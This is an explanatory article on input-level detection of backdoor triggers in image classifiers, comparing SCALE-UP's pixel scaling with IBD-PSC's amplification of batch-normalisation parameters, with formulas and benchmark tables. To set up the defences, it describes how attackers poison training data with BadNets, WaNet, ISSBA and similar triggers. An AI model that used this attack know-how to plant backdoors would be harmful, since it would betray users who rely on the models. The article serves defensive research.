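# Detecting backdoor triggers by testing whether a prediction survives scaling and corruption

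## Backdoors, triggers and the idea of a consistency test

An image classifier gives a picture one label, such as "stop sign" or "airplane", from a fixed list. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has built into the classifier. The backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture carries a particular mark or change, called the trigger, it returns a target label that the attacker chose beforehand, regardless of what the picture shows.

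Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing time, so many users send the work to a cloud provider, or download a finished model and adapt it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a malicious supplier can insert a backdoor in either case. They built a street-sign classifier that labeled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than 1%. A buyer who accepts any model above a certain accuracy on held-out pictures will accept this one, because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

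Some defences try to find the backdoor in the model or train it away, which usually takes more computing power than the buyer has. Input-level detection needs less. It leaves the model as it is and examines each incoming picture. Consistency tests are one family of such detectors. They disturb the picture or the model, repeat the prediction and score how the prediction changes.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

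Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set-up with CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker stamps a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white grid in the lower right corner of 5,000 training images and relabels them all as class 0, "airplane". The share of training images altered, here 10%, is the poisoning rate. The victim then trains a network on the mixture of altered and unaltered images in the ordinary way.

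A short formula describes the stamping. If $x$ is the original image and $t$ the trigger pattern, the triggered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. For the corner grid, $m$ is 1 on the nine pixels and 0 everywhere else. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make a sum of two parts as small as possible. In the notation of Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, it is

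$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N_b}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'_j;\theta),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a prediction is from the label in the training set. The first part covers the $N_b$ clean images (45,000 in the example) and falls when the model gives each its true label $y_i$. The second covers the $N_p$ poisoned images (5,000) and falls when the model gives them the target label $y_t$. Those 5,000 images show horses, ships, frogs and trucks and have only the grid in common, so the model learns to associate the grid with $y_t$.

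A model can learn a backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The backdoored model that Hou and colleagues trained labelled 92.9% of clean test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and assigned 100% of triggered ones to class 0 (its attack success rate). In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network of the same design with and without a BadNets backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy from 92.26% to 91.95%, a difference too small to notice in use.

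### The attacks that recur

Later attacks change the trigger, the labelling or the stage at which the attacker steps in. Twelve of them come up again and again in tests of detectors:

- BadNets, the original attack by Gu and colleagues, stamps the same small patch on every image.
- Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, so that the mask $m$ has one small value everywhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise.
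- WaNet bends the image slightly and smoothly, and adds nothing to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, also trained the model to give the right label under other, random warps, so that only the attacker's warp opens the backdoor.
- ISSBA, which also goes by SSBA, uses a neural network to hide a short string in each image as invisible noise. The noise differs from image to image, as Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, describe.
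- The input-aware attack (IAD or Dynamic in some tables) generates a separate trigger for each image, and that trigger fails on other images. It comes from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.
- BATT, by Xu and colleagues, rotates the image by 16 degrees or shifts it by 6 pixels. The other training images get smaller random rotations or shifts and keep their true labels.
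- Label-Consistent, by Turner, Tsipras and Madry in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong. The attacker first makes those images harder to recognise, which pushes the model to rely on the trigger, according to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020).
- TUAP also leaves the labels correct. Its trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern across the whole image that pushes almost any picture towards the target class.
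- Narcissus is another attack with correct labels, for an attacker who has only limited information about the training set.
- TaCT has a trigger that works only on images from certain source classes.
- Adap-Patch is a patch attack against defences that expect triggered and clean images to form separate groups inside the model.
- SRA needs no poisoned data. The attacker takes a finished model and overwrites the parameters of a narrow part of it.

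These attacks assume different kinds of access. In BadNets, Blend, ISSBA, BATT and the attacks with correct labels, the attacker needs only write access to the training data. In WaNet and the input-aware attack, the attacker runs the training, and in SRA the attacker edits the finished model.

Attackers moved away from the fixed patch to evade defences. Li and colleagues argued that earlier defences worked mostly because every triggered image carried the same trigger, which a defender could reconstruct or recognise. WaNet is also harder for people to spot. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to pick out the altered images, they misjudged 28% of the pictures in the WaNet test and under 8% for each of four older attacks. A detector that has to handle all these attacks cannot depend on what the trigger looks like.

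### Disturb, then predict again

A consistency test tries to avoid that dependence by looking only at how the prediction behaves. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on the incoming image and note the label.
2. Disturb the image or the model, usually several times and at several strengths. The defender might brighten the image, blur it, or multiply some of the model's parameters.
3. Run the prediction again for each disturbed version.
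4. Reduce the answers to a single score, such as the share of versions that keep the first label, and compare it with a threshold. An image on the wrong side of the threshold counts as suspicious.

The idea rests on the two-part loss, which trains the model to label a clean image of a ship by the ship and a triggered one by the trigger. A disturbance may ruin one kind of evidence and leave the other intact. The defender does not need to know what the trigger is, only whether its presence raises or lowers the score.

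*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the forerunner of the scaling and corruption tests, overlays other images on the incoming one and flags it if the predicted classes vary too little. It needs the model's probabilities and a stock of clean images, and it assumes that the trigger works on any image.

A consistency test classifies a single image as triggered or clean. Guo et al. and Hou et al. both warn that filtering inputs leaves the backdoor in the model and does not recover the trigger. IBD-PSC also does not recover the true class of an image it blocks. The threshold is hard to set in practice, because a defender normally has no triggered examples.

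### What the defender can see

The disturbances a defender can use depend on their access to the model. With hard-label access, the defender submits an image and gets back only a label. A company that pays for a hosted classifier has this kind of access, as does someone with a device whose built-in model is sealed. Such a defender can alter only the image, and can count label changes but not measure a loss of confidence. SCALE-UP works under these conditions, and so does TeCo, a detector that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*.

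Some hosted services also return a probability for every class, so a customer can see confidence fall from 0.99 to 0.60 while the label stays the same. STRIP requires these probabilities.

IBD-PSC needs white-box access, which means that the defender has the model file and can read and change its parameters, for example after downloading the model from a public repository. Such a defender could in principle try to remove the backdoor, but Hou and colleagues assume the defender lacks the computing power for that.

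The methods also differ in how many clean images they need. TeCo needs none. SCALE-UP has one version that needs none and another that uses a few from each class (100 per class in the experiments), while Hou and colleagues gave IBD-PSC 100 in total. A small firm that rents a classifier may easily find 100 correctly labelled images, but finding 100 for each of 200 classes would be much harder.

### How to measure a detector

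At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Gao and colleagues instead report a false rejection rate, which is the false positive rate, and a false acceptance rate, which is the share of triggered inputs let through. Changing the threshold to flag more inputs raises both the true and false positive rates, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

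AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Suppose three triggered images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two clean images score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one triggered and one clean image, the triggered image scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, which matters for detectors whose score can take only a few values. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones.

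F1 judges the detector at one chosen threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are triggered, with recall, another name for the true positive rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot \text{precision}\cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example flags the images scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Two of these are triggered, out of three triggered images in total, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The false positive rate is 1/2.

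A detector can rank inputs well and still have a badly placed threshold. When Hou and colleagues tested the TeCo detector against the BATT attack on CIFAR-10, they measured an AUROC of 0.914 but an F1 of 0.673.

Unlike AUROC, F1 also depends on the proportion of inputs that are triggered. Benchmark scores on either metric are a poor guide to how much of a problem false alarms will be in deployment, where triggered inputs are probably rare. If 10 of 10,000 incoming images carry a trigger, a detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the clean images will raise about 510 alarms, of which about 500 are false.

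### Three views of what gives a triggered input away

SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and TeCo all follow the four steps, but they differ in what they disturb and what counts as a warning sign. In SCALE-UP, the defender multiplies the image's pixel values, and the warning sign is a prediction that stays the same. Guo and colleagues hold that triggered images keep their label under this scaling, while clean images tend to lose theirs. Hou and colleagues also treat unusual stability as the warning sign in IBD-PSC, but they multiply parameters inside the model rather than pixel values. In TeCo, Liu and colleagues apply fifteen kinds of corruption to the image, such as noise, and the warning sign is uneven robustness. They report that predictions for triggered images withstand some kinds strongly but change quickly under others, whereas predictions for clean images hold up about equally well against most of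 them.

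## The view that triggered images keep their label when pixels are amplified

SCALE-UP grew out of an experiment on the brightness of triggers. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) asked whether a backdoor still works when the trigger on a test image differs from the one used in training, as it may when a camera photographs a real sticker. They planted BadNets backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a 3-by-3 square of black and mid-grey pixels (0 and 128 on a scale of 0 to 255). At test time they changed the grey pixels to other values on that scale and measured the attack success rate for each. Darkening the grey pixels sharply reduced the rate, while brightening them made no significant difference.

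The position of the square mattered too. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%, and Li and colleagues based a defence on this. Users who know nothing about the trigger can still alter it by transforming the whole image. Shrinking each image by four pixels and padding it back to full size at random positions cut the success rate of BadNets on VGG-19, a standard network design, from 100% to 1.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.6%.

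Guo and colleagues also assumed that the defender cannot locate the trigger, but they looked for a change that the trigger survives. The defender cannot brighten the trigger alone and watch the prediction, so their method multiplies every pixel, which brightens the trigger wherever it is. With the square from the 2021 experiment, any multiplier of 2 or more turns the grey pixels to 255 and leaves the black ones at 0, which reproduces the brightest trigger in that experiment. Multiplication also brightens the rest of the picture, and the detector depends on this damaging the ordinary evidence, such as the outline and colours of a ship, more than it damages the trigger.

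The brightness finding gives this step only modest support. Guo and colleagues cite it as showing that higher trigger values do not hinder an attack and may even help it. Li and colleagues reported no significant effect for one small trigger, and cautioned that the exact relation between a trigger's appearance and its success is hard to describe. They also left the rest of the image unchanged, so they did not test whether a trigger still works when its surroundings are several times brighter.

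### Confidence under amplification

Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks, a standard design, on CIFAR-10. They used the BadNets attack, whose trigger was a 4-by-4 square of random pixel values, and the ISSBA attack, whose trigger is invisible noise. They took the code for both from *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), an open-source toolbox of attacks and defences, and poisoned enough training images to reach an attack success rate of at least 99%.

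They recorded the label the model first gave each clean and triggered image. They then multiplied the pixel values by increasingly large factors, clipped anything above the maximum, and recorded the probability the model still assigned to that label. Finally, they plotted the average probability against the multiplier, separately for a clean model and each backdoored model.

In the clean model, average confidence fell for both clean and triggered images. In the backdoored models, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. Guo and colleagues call this scaled prediction consistency.

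The clean model serves as a control. If a small square of random pixels made any picture easier to recognise after brightening, triggered images would have been stable in the clean model too. They were not, so the stability must come from what the backdoored model learned in training. The gap appeared again with VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. The paper reports that clean images lost confidence significantly faster than triggered ones there, which is a weaker claim than saying that triggered images held steady.

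Averages can also hide a lot of overlap between clean and triggered images. Some clean images may keep their label at every multiplier, and some triggered images may lose theirs. The curves show that a signal exists, but a detector has to judge images one at a time, so detection results are needed to show how well the signal separates them.

In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues offer the intuition that a network responds to a trigger more linearly than to ordinary features, roughly as $f(x)=ax+b$, so a brighter trigger still pushes the prediction towards the target label. The paper adds a theorem about a simplified kernel model.

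### From five copies to one score

A defender with hard-label access cannot plot confidence, so SCALE-UP counts labels. The defender submits the image, then submits copies with all pixel values multiplied by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and works out the share of copies that keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{I}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the label the model gives to image $x$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of $|\mathcal{S}|=5$ multipliers. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they differ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the defender clips every product to that range.

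Suppose the model labels an incoming picture "airplane". The table lists the five copies, along with the red, green and blue values of one brown pixel in the picture.

| Multiplier | The brown pixel becomes | Label | Same as the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | airplane | |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | airplane | yes |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | airplane | yes |
| 7 | 1, 1, 0.7 | airplane | yes |
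| 9 | 1, 1, 0.9 | bird | no |
| 11 | 1, 1, 1 | bird | no |

Three of the five copies keep the label, so the SPC value is 0.6. The pixel goes from brown to orange to pale yellow to white. Clipping changes its hue because the red and green values stop at 1 while the blue value keeps rising.

The defender flags an image if its SPC value is greater than a threshold $T$. With $T=0.5$, the picture above is flagged. With $T=0.6$, it passes because its score only equals the threshold. With five copies, the score can take only six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), so few thresholds give different results. Guo and colleagues leave the choice of $T$ to the defender and evaluate their method by AUROC, which does not require choosing one.

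The coarse score can make the detector useless when false alarms have to be rare. *IDEA* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that operate graphical user interfaces, adapted SCALE-UP to such agents and set the threshold on 1,000 clean steps, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. For every backdoored agent, the threshold equaled the highest possible score, so no step could exceed it and the detector never raised an alarm on clean or triggered steps. The same would happen with an image classifier if more than 1% of clean images kept their label in all five amplified copies.

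A longer list of multipliers gives a finer score but requires more queries. When Guo and colleagues varied the multipliers on Tiny ImageNet, detection improved as they extended the range, and in most cases it was best once the range reached 11. Detection of TUAP was the most sensitive to the choice of multipliers.

### Correcting for classes that are stable anyway

Clean images of some classes keep their label when brightened more often than those of other classes. Guo and colleagues saw such differences in models backdoored with BadNets, Label-Consistent and ISSBA. A single threshold for all classes will wrongly flag many clean images from the classes whose labels change least.

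The second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this with a few clean images from each class. For each class $i$, the defender computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the clean images' SPC values. When a new image arrives, the defender adjusts its SPC value using the mean and standard deviation for the class that the model predicted. Detection on Tiny ImageNet improved with the number of clean images and levelled off at about 100 per class. The main experiments used 100 per class, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

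The usual way to make such an adjustment is the standard score, $(\mathrm{SPC}-\mu)/\sigma$, which measures how many standard deviations an image lies above the mean of its class. The formula printed in the paper is different:

$$\mathrm{NSPC}(x)=\mathrm{SPC}(x)-\frac{\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label. The two can disagree badly. The next table takes an image with an SPC value of 0.8 and scores it under three possible predictions, with invented class statistics.

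| Predicted class | Mean of clean images | Standard deviation | Standard score | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| airplane | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | −2.2 |
| truck | 0.2 | 0.05 | 12 | −3.2 |

Clean trucks almost never score as high as 0.8 in this example, so the standard score makes the truck by far the most suspicious. The printed formula instead makes it the least suspicious, because dividing by a small deviation increases the amount subtracted.

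It is unclear which formula produced the published results. Guo and colleagues say they were inspired by batch normalisation, a training technique that subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, which suggests the standard score. But they also write that they "automatically balance" the formula's two terms to bring them to the same level, without explaining how. This fits the printed version, which has two separate terms. The instructions in their public code repository cover extracting SPC values and rerunning the WaNet test, but don't include a formula for the correction. Anyone who reimplements this version should first compare both formulas on clean data.

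When an attack has one target label, the model gives that label to every successful triggered image, so the defender corrects them all with the statistics of the target class. If clean images of that class are very stable, a standard-score correction makes all the triggered images look less suspicious.

### Results on six attacks

Guo and colleagues tested both versions against BadNets, Label-Consistent, TUAP, WaNet, ISSBA and PhysicalBA. Li and colleagues built PhysicalBA to defeat their own defence. In this attack, the attacker randomly flips and shrinks the poisoned images during training so that the trigger still works after such changes. Poisoning rates were between 5% and 10%, and attack success rates were above 97%. The test sets contained clean and triggered images, plus copies of both with a little random noise.

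In the table, the first AUROC in each cell is for the version that needs no clean images, and the second is for the version that uses 100 clean images per class.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 / 0.971 | 0.936 / 0.947 | 0.936 / 0.936 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.947 / 0.954 | 0.904 / 0.911 | 0.846 / 0.851 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 / 0.970 | 0.939 / 0.939 | 0.907 / 0.907 |
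| TUAP | 0.816 / 0.830 | 0.763 / 0.763 | 0.858 / 0.888 |
| WaNet | 0.918 / 0.925 | 0.943 / 0.946 | 0.893 / 0.904 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 / 0.945 | 0.948 / 0.949 | 0.767 / 0.836 |
| Average | 0.928 / 0.933 | 0.905 / 0.909 | 0.868 / 0.887 |

SCALE-UP's good scores on WaNet and ISSBA are the main argument for it, because the older detectors in the comparison mostly failed on these two attacks. On CIFAR-10, STRIP did slightly better than SCALE-UP on BadNets (0.989) but was no better than guessing on WaNet (0.475) and ISSBA (0.498), even though it uses the model's probabilities. On Tiny ImageNet, the best rival scored 0.503 on WaNet, against 0.946 for SCALE-UP. DeepSweep was the strongest competitor on average, at 0.802 on CIFAR-10, where it ran without its fine-tuning stage, which a defender with hard-label access could not carry out.

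With ResNet, detection was weakest for TUAP, at 0.763 on Tiny ImageNet. Two simpler detectors did better there, with Li and colleagues' shrinking defence reaching 0.866 and a detector that looks for artefacts in the image's frequency spectrum reaching 0.837. With VGG-19, TUAP was easier to detect, but without clean images ISSBA dropped from 0.948 to 0.767. Detection therefore depends on the network design as well as the trigger, and a defender who rents a model they can't inspect may not know its design.

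The per-class correction helped little with ResNet, adding 0.005 to the average on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on Tiny ImageNet. With VGG-19 it added 0.019, mostly from a gain on ISSBA. The correction may not account for all of these gains, since the paper describes training the models for this version somewhat differently, with a few additional poisoned images aimed at labels other than the target. The case for SCALE-UP rests on the plain SPC value, so the doubt about the formula does not affect it much.

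The Tiny ImageNet results also call for caution, because the backdoored models' clean accuracy was as low as 37%. A model that is unsure of its predictions on clean images will probably change them easily when the images get brighter. That would make clean images easier to tell from triggered ones than they would be with a more accurate classifier.

Guo and colleagues also varied the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed above 0.93 for larger patches. On CIFAR-10, they tested a trigger that works only on images from one class, which violates an assumption behind STRIP. SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.971, while STRIP's fell to 0.617. When they extended a BadNets attack to target every label in CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's AUROC was still at least 0.883.

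That last result does not carry over to every attack with many targets. *FLARE* (2024) covers all-to-all attacks, in which a triggered image's label depends on its original class, and untargeted attacks, which aim only at a wrong answer. The researchers perturbed 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of them poisoned, and measured how much the model's confidence in its initially predicted label fell. Under both kinds of attack, it fell about as much for poisoned images as for clean ones. The stability that Guo and colleagues found seems to require a trigger that leads to one fixed label whatever the picture shows.

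### What the method asks of the defender

The plain version of SCALE-UP needs only hard-label access and no clean images, and the defender does no training.

The method adds little running time when the copies of an image are processed in parallel. Guo and colleagues submitted all the copies in one batch to a single graphics card and measured about 5% more time than ordinary prediction. Among the detectors they compared, only the shrinking defence was faster. But the method makes six predictions per image, so a customer who pays per query would pay six times as much, and a server already at full capacity would probably slow down by far more than 5%.

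SCALE-UP also requires the backdoored model to have learned its trigger very thoroughly, which the defender cannot easily check. Guo and colleagues warn that detection may get much worse when the attack success rate is low, as it can be at low poisoning rates. They also found that the method can fail on simple tasks, such as classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They suspect that when the data are so uniform, the model overfits the clean images too, so its predictions on them also stay the same when they are brightened. The failure on traffic signs is awkward because altered traffic signs are the standard example of what a backdoor could do.

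The model must also respond to the overall level of its input. *STEP* (2026) tested SCALE-UP on a speaker-recognition model, multiplying the amplitude of the sound instead of pixel values. SCALE-UP's AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.501 for all seven attacks, which is chance level. *STEP* attributes this to a mismatch between the two domains, since amplification strengthens a trigger in image models that normalise all inputs by the same fixed values. A model that instead rescales each recording by its own loudness cancels the multiplication, so every copy keeps its label, with or without a trigger. The same would apply to an image service that adjusts the brightness of each upload before classifying it.

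SCALE-UP became a standard point of comparison. In 2024 Hou and colleagues called it the most advanced input-level detector they knew of, and *TED++* (2025) still lists it among the well-known ones. Both papers criticise it because pixel values cannot go above 255, which limits how far a defender can amplify an image. Hou and colleagues instead multiply the network's parameters, which have no such limit.

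## The view that the model should be disturbed instead of the image

The ceiling on pixel values can mislead SCALE-UP in two ways, according to Hou and colleagues. A clean picture made up only of black and white pixels does not change when multiplied, since zero stays zero and white is already at the maximum. Every copy keeps its label, so SCALE-UP wrongly flags the picture. SCALE-UP can also miss a triggered picture. If the trigger is a white square and the defender multiplies every pixel by 5, the light areas around the square turn white too, so the square disappears and the prediction changes.

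The maximum pixel value is a firm limit only for defenders who must submit ordinary images. A defender who has the model file could skip the clipping and feed in values that no image file can store. A prediction also depends on the network's parameters, so IBD-PSC, a method by Hou and colleagues, amplifies the parameters of the batch normalisation layers and leaves the image unchanged.

### How amplification builds up in batch normalisation

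Each layer of an image network passes on numbers called features, which record how strongly some pattern is present. Batch normalisation keeps these numbers in a manageable range. For a feature $a$, the layer returns

$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ during training. IBD-PSC multiplies both by 1.5, which makes $b$ exactly 1.5 times as large.

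The next batch normalisation layer's effect on the larger number depends on where its $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from. During training, the layer computes them from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of each. At test time it uses the stored averages, so a prediction does not depend on the other images in the batch. These averages do not change when a defender amplifies an earlier layer.

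Suppose a layer has a stored mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. It normally turns a feature of 4 into 2. If the defender has amplified the previous layer by 1.5, and the steps in between preserve that factor, the feature arrives as 6. Subtracting the stored mean gives 4, and the layer's own amplification by 1.5 turns this into 6, three times the normal output. If the layer instead recomputed its statistics from a batch of amplified features, it would get a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. It would then normalise the 6 to 2 and output 3, so the earlier amplification would have no effect.

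A small factor applied to many layers can therefore produce a large change. Hou and colleagues measured the length of the last feature vector before classification and found that both its average and its spread grew as they amplified more layers. They amplified many layers because amplifying only one sometimes required an unreasonably large factor.

Hou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, WaNet and BATT backdoors, at a poisoning rate of 10%. They amplified more and more of each network's twenty batch normalisation layers, working backwards from the last, and recorded the average confidence in the original label over 2,000 test images. In a clean model, which served as the control, confidence fell at almost the same rate for images with and without the trigger. In all three backdoored models, it fell for clean images and hardly changed for triggered ones. Guo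 and colleagues had found the same pattern when they amplified pixels, also using a clean model as the control. Hou and colleagues also offer a theorem that, when features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, large enough amplification drives every image to the target label.

### From five amplified models to one score

The defender has to decide how many layers to amplify. With too few, clean images keep their labels and look triggered. IBD-PSC settles this with 100 correctly labelled clean images:

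1. Multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the last batch normalisation layer by 1.5, and measure the share of the clean images that the altered model gets wrong.
2. Extend the amplification backwards one layer at a time until the error passes 60%. Call the number of amplified layers $k$.
3. Build five altered models, in which the last $k$, $k+1$, $k+2$, $k+3$ and $k+4$ layers are amplified.
4. For each incoming image, take the label $y'$ that the original model predicts and average the five altered models' confidence in that label.

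The average is the PSC value:

$$\mathrm{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=k}^{k+4}\hat{F}_i(x)_{y'}$$

Here $\hat{F}_i(x)_{y'}$ is the probability that the model with $i$ amplified layers assigns to $y'$. (The formula in the paper starts the sum at $i=1$, which fits neither the accompanying text nor the division by the number of models.) The defender flags the image if its PSC value is above 0.9.

On one backdoored ResNet-18, the search stopped at $k=10$, so the five altered models had 10 to 14 amplified layers. Suppose the original model labels a picture "airplane", and the five altered models assign that label probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.82. The PSC value is the average of these, 0.93, and the defender blocks the picture. If the last probability were 0.62, the PSC value would be 0.89 and the picture would pass, even though all five models would still label it an airplane.

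A detector that counted labels would give both pictures the highest possible score. Hou and colleagues built such a version for comparison, and it wrongly flagged more clean images. Using confidence also produces a continuous score, so IBD-PSC avoids the problem SCALE-UP has with its six possible values.

Most of the method's settings can vary without much harm. In tests on BadNets, WaNet and BATT, detection improved as the factor rose from 1 and levelled off at about 1.5. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 gave high F1 scores. Changing the error limit from 60% made little difference for BadNets and WaNet, though F1 fluctuated for BATT. Using more altered models, up to five, improved detection of WaNet and BATT. For most attacks the detector worked about as well with fewer than 100 clean images, and Hou and colleagues suggest that 25 can be enough.

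### Results on three collections of images

Hou and colleagues used the same settings for all their main tests, which covered CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs of GTSRB, and 200 classes of photographs from ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then F1.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 / 0.967 | 0.968 / 0.965 | 1.000 / 0.992 |
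| Blend | 0.998 / 0.960 | 0.953 / 0.928 | 0.989 / 0.833 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.972 / 0.942 | 0.940 / 0.946 | 0.994 / 0.988 |
| Input-aware | 0.983 / 0.952 | 0.970 / 0.971 | 0.994 / 0.996 |
| WaNet | 0.984 / 0.956 | 0.986 / 0.973 | 0.967 / 0.981 |
| ISSBA | 1.000 / 0.986 | 0.972 / 0.971 | 0.989 / 0.987 |
| BATT | 0.999 / 0.966 | 0.969 / 0.968 | 0.998 / 0.998 |
| Average, as published | 0.992 / 0.961 | 0.969 / 0.962 | 0.990 / 0.974 |

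The published averages differ from the row means by up to 0.006, too little to change the overall result. No AUROC is below 0.94. The traffic-sign results matter because Guo and colleagues had found that SCALE-UP can fail on that dataset. Weak classifiers cannot explain the ImageNet results, though they might explain those of SCALE-UP on Tiny ImageNet. Six of the seven backdoored ImageNet models labelled between 77% and 82% of clean images correctly, and the seventh, for BATT, labelled 70% correctly.

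The researchers also tried six other attacks on CIFAR-10. AUROC was 0.939 for Narcissus and at least 0.976 for Label-Consistent, TaCT, SRA, Adap-Patch and BPP (in which the adversary controls the training). For Label-Consistent, F1 was only 0.834 even though AUROC was 0.980. Blend on the ImageNet subset shows a similar gap, so 0.9 is a poor threshold in both cases.

IBD-PSC also worked at lower poisoning rates, which Guo and colleagues had named as a likely weakness of SCALE-UP. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.966 for BadNets, WaNet and BATT at rates from 2% to 10%.

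These backdoors all lead to a single target label. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) examines backdoors with several target labels, where the label a triggered image receives depends on its original class. The paper amplified an increasing number of batch normalisation layers and tracked the share of triggered images that still received the attacker's label. That share held steady with one target class and dropped rapidly with more. The paper suggests that a model with several targets still has to recognise what the image shows to choose the target, so its predictions for triggered images are as easy to upset as those for clean ones. *FLARE* found the same limit by a different method, which suggests that the limit applies to stability under disturbance in general and not just to one detector.

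### Why the choice of layers matters

IBD-PSC amplifies layers starting from the end of the network because earlier research had found that triggers, especially elaborate ones, tend to appear as complex features in the deeper layers. Hou and colleagues tested this choice by amplifying all twenty layers instead. The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10, again with AUROC first and F1 second.

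| Attack | Last layers, chosen by the search | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 / 0.967 | 0.961 / 0.949 |
| WaNet | 0.984 / 0.956 | 0.938 / 0.941 |
| Narcissus | 0.939 / 0.924 | 0.992 / 0.938 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.999 / 0.961 | 0.679 / 0 |
| Blend | 0.998 / 0.960 | 0.664 / 0.060 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.980 / 0.834 | 0.224 / 0 |

For some attacks the choice of layers hardly matters, and for Narcissus amplifying everything even helps. For others it decides whether the detector works at all. An F1 of 0 means that the detector caught no triggered images at the threshold of 0.9. With Label-Consistent, even the ranking was far worse than guessing. (The paper's text lists WaNet among the failures, but its own figures show Adap-Patch failing instead.)

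Amplifying the layers from the first one forwards also worked well against BadNets and ISSBA but poorly against Blend, BATT and Label-Consistent. Hou and colleagues suggest that in the early layers the features of these triggers look much like ordinary features, so amplification cannot separate them.

Triggered images are therefore stable only when the defender amplifies certain layers by a certain amount, and the search for $k$ has to find that range using clean images alone. The search succeeded for all the attacks in the main tests, but nothing in the method would show a defender that it had failed.

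The direction of scaling also matters. Multiplying the parameters by factors between 0.1 and 0.9 lowered AUROC for BadNets, WaNet and BATT, and brought F1 close to zero. Shrinking the parameters makes the final features smaller, and it seems to be large features that push clean images away from their labels.

Hou and colleagues also used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map, to compare how far the two kinds of amplification move an image in the model's last hidden layer. Amplifying parameters moved clean images further than amplifying pixels did, and triggered images moved less than clean ones in both cases. This fits the argument about the pixel ceiling, though distances on a t-SNE map are only a rough guide to distances inside the model.

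### What the method asks of the defender

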